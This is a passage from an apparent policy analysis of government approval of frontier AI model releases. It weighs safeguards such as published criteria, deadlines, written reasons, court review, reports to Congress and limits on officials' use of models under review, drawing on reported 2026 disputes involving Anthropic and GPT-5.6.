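**Published criteria** would have helped most in June. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Fable's flaw was, and RUSI reports that they began working on a way to rate such flaws only after the government shut the model down. With a published scale, outsiders could have asked whether officials had treated GPT-5.6 the same way. The exact test questions could have stayed secret. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's powers to inspect models, which are set out in law. But China publishes its political criteria,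 so publication protects people only if the law also limits what the criteria can cover.

**Deadlines** would have made little difference to the known release decisions. The export controls lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 delay lasted 12, both within the 30 days that the June order allows for a review. A deadline would matter more for the reported cryptography pause, which has no public end date. Officials could also ignore a deadline unless missing it had a consequence, such as automatic permission.

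Written reasons make selective treatment easier to prove later. Anthropic at least received a letter in June, but the public has seen no reasons for the GPT-5.6 delay, or for the several models that VandeHei says the administration rejected or pulled back. An official can cite "national security" for any refusal, so the law should require the government to name the specific model ability or security failure behind it, with a classified annex where necessary.

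**Court review** has the most mixed record. The California ruling shows that judges can recognise retaliation, even in a dispute about national security. But the appeals court ruled about seven months after the dispute began, by which time a developer might have replaced the model. Anthropic also chose not to challenge the June controls, and HSF Kramer advises other companies that cooperation may get faster results than litigation. A company that will soon need another approval has even more reason not to sue. A judge should therefore have to confirm every refusal or restriction quickly, as suggested for stop orders, whether or not the developer asks.

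**Reports to Congress** would have been useful because the companies stayed quiet. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that Democrats were still asking the White House for the framework in October. An approval law could copy the FRONTIER Act's duty to send Congress every order. Congress may do nothing with these reports if the president's party controls it, so they should also go to the opposition's senior members on the relevant committees.

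**A ban on officials' use of models under review** would address the danger that the approval process creates. Testers could work on the company's premises, with another body checking logs of their work, and couldn't take copies of the weights. An agency that wanted to use the model would have to buy access like any other customer. The ban would also have to cover what testers learn, because an agency can exploit a weakness in encryption without using the model again. The law could set a deadline for officials to report a flaw to the people who can fix it.

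This ban would be easiest to enforce if the reviewers did not work for an intelligence agency. But VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to test the top models thoroughly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the civilian cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for the tests has lost a third of its staff. Congress would have to fund a capable civilian reviewer first, or accept that the NSA would see every unreleased model.

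Most of these safeguards apply to formal decisions, but the government delayed GPT-5.6 with a request and reportedly tried to pause the cryptography research the same way. An approval law should treat any official request to delay or limit a model as a decision that the official must record, justify and report. An official could still make an unrecorded phone call, but that would break the law, and an employee who heard about it could report a specific violation.
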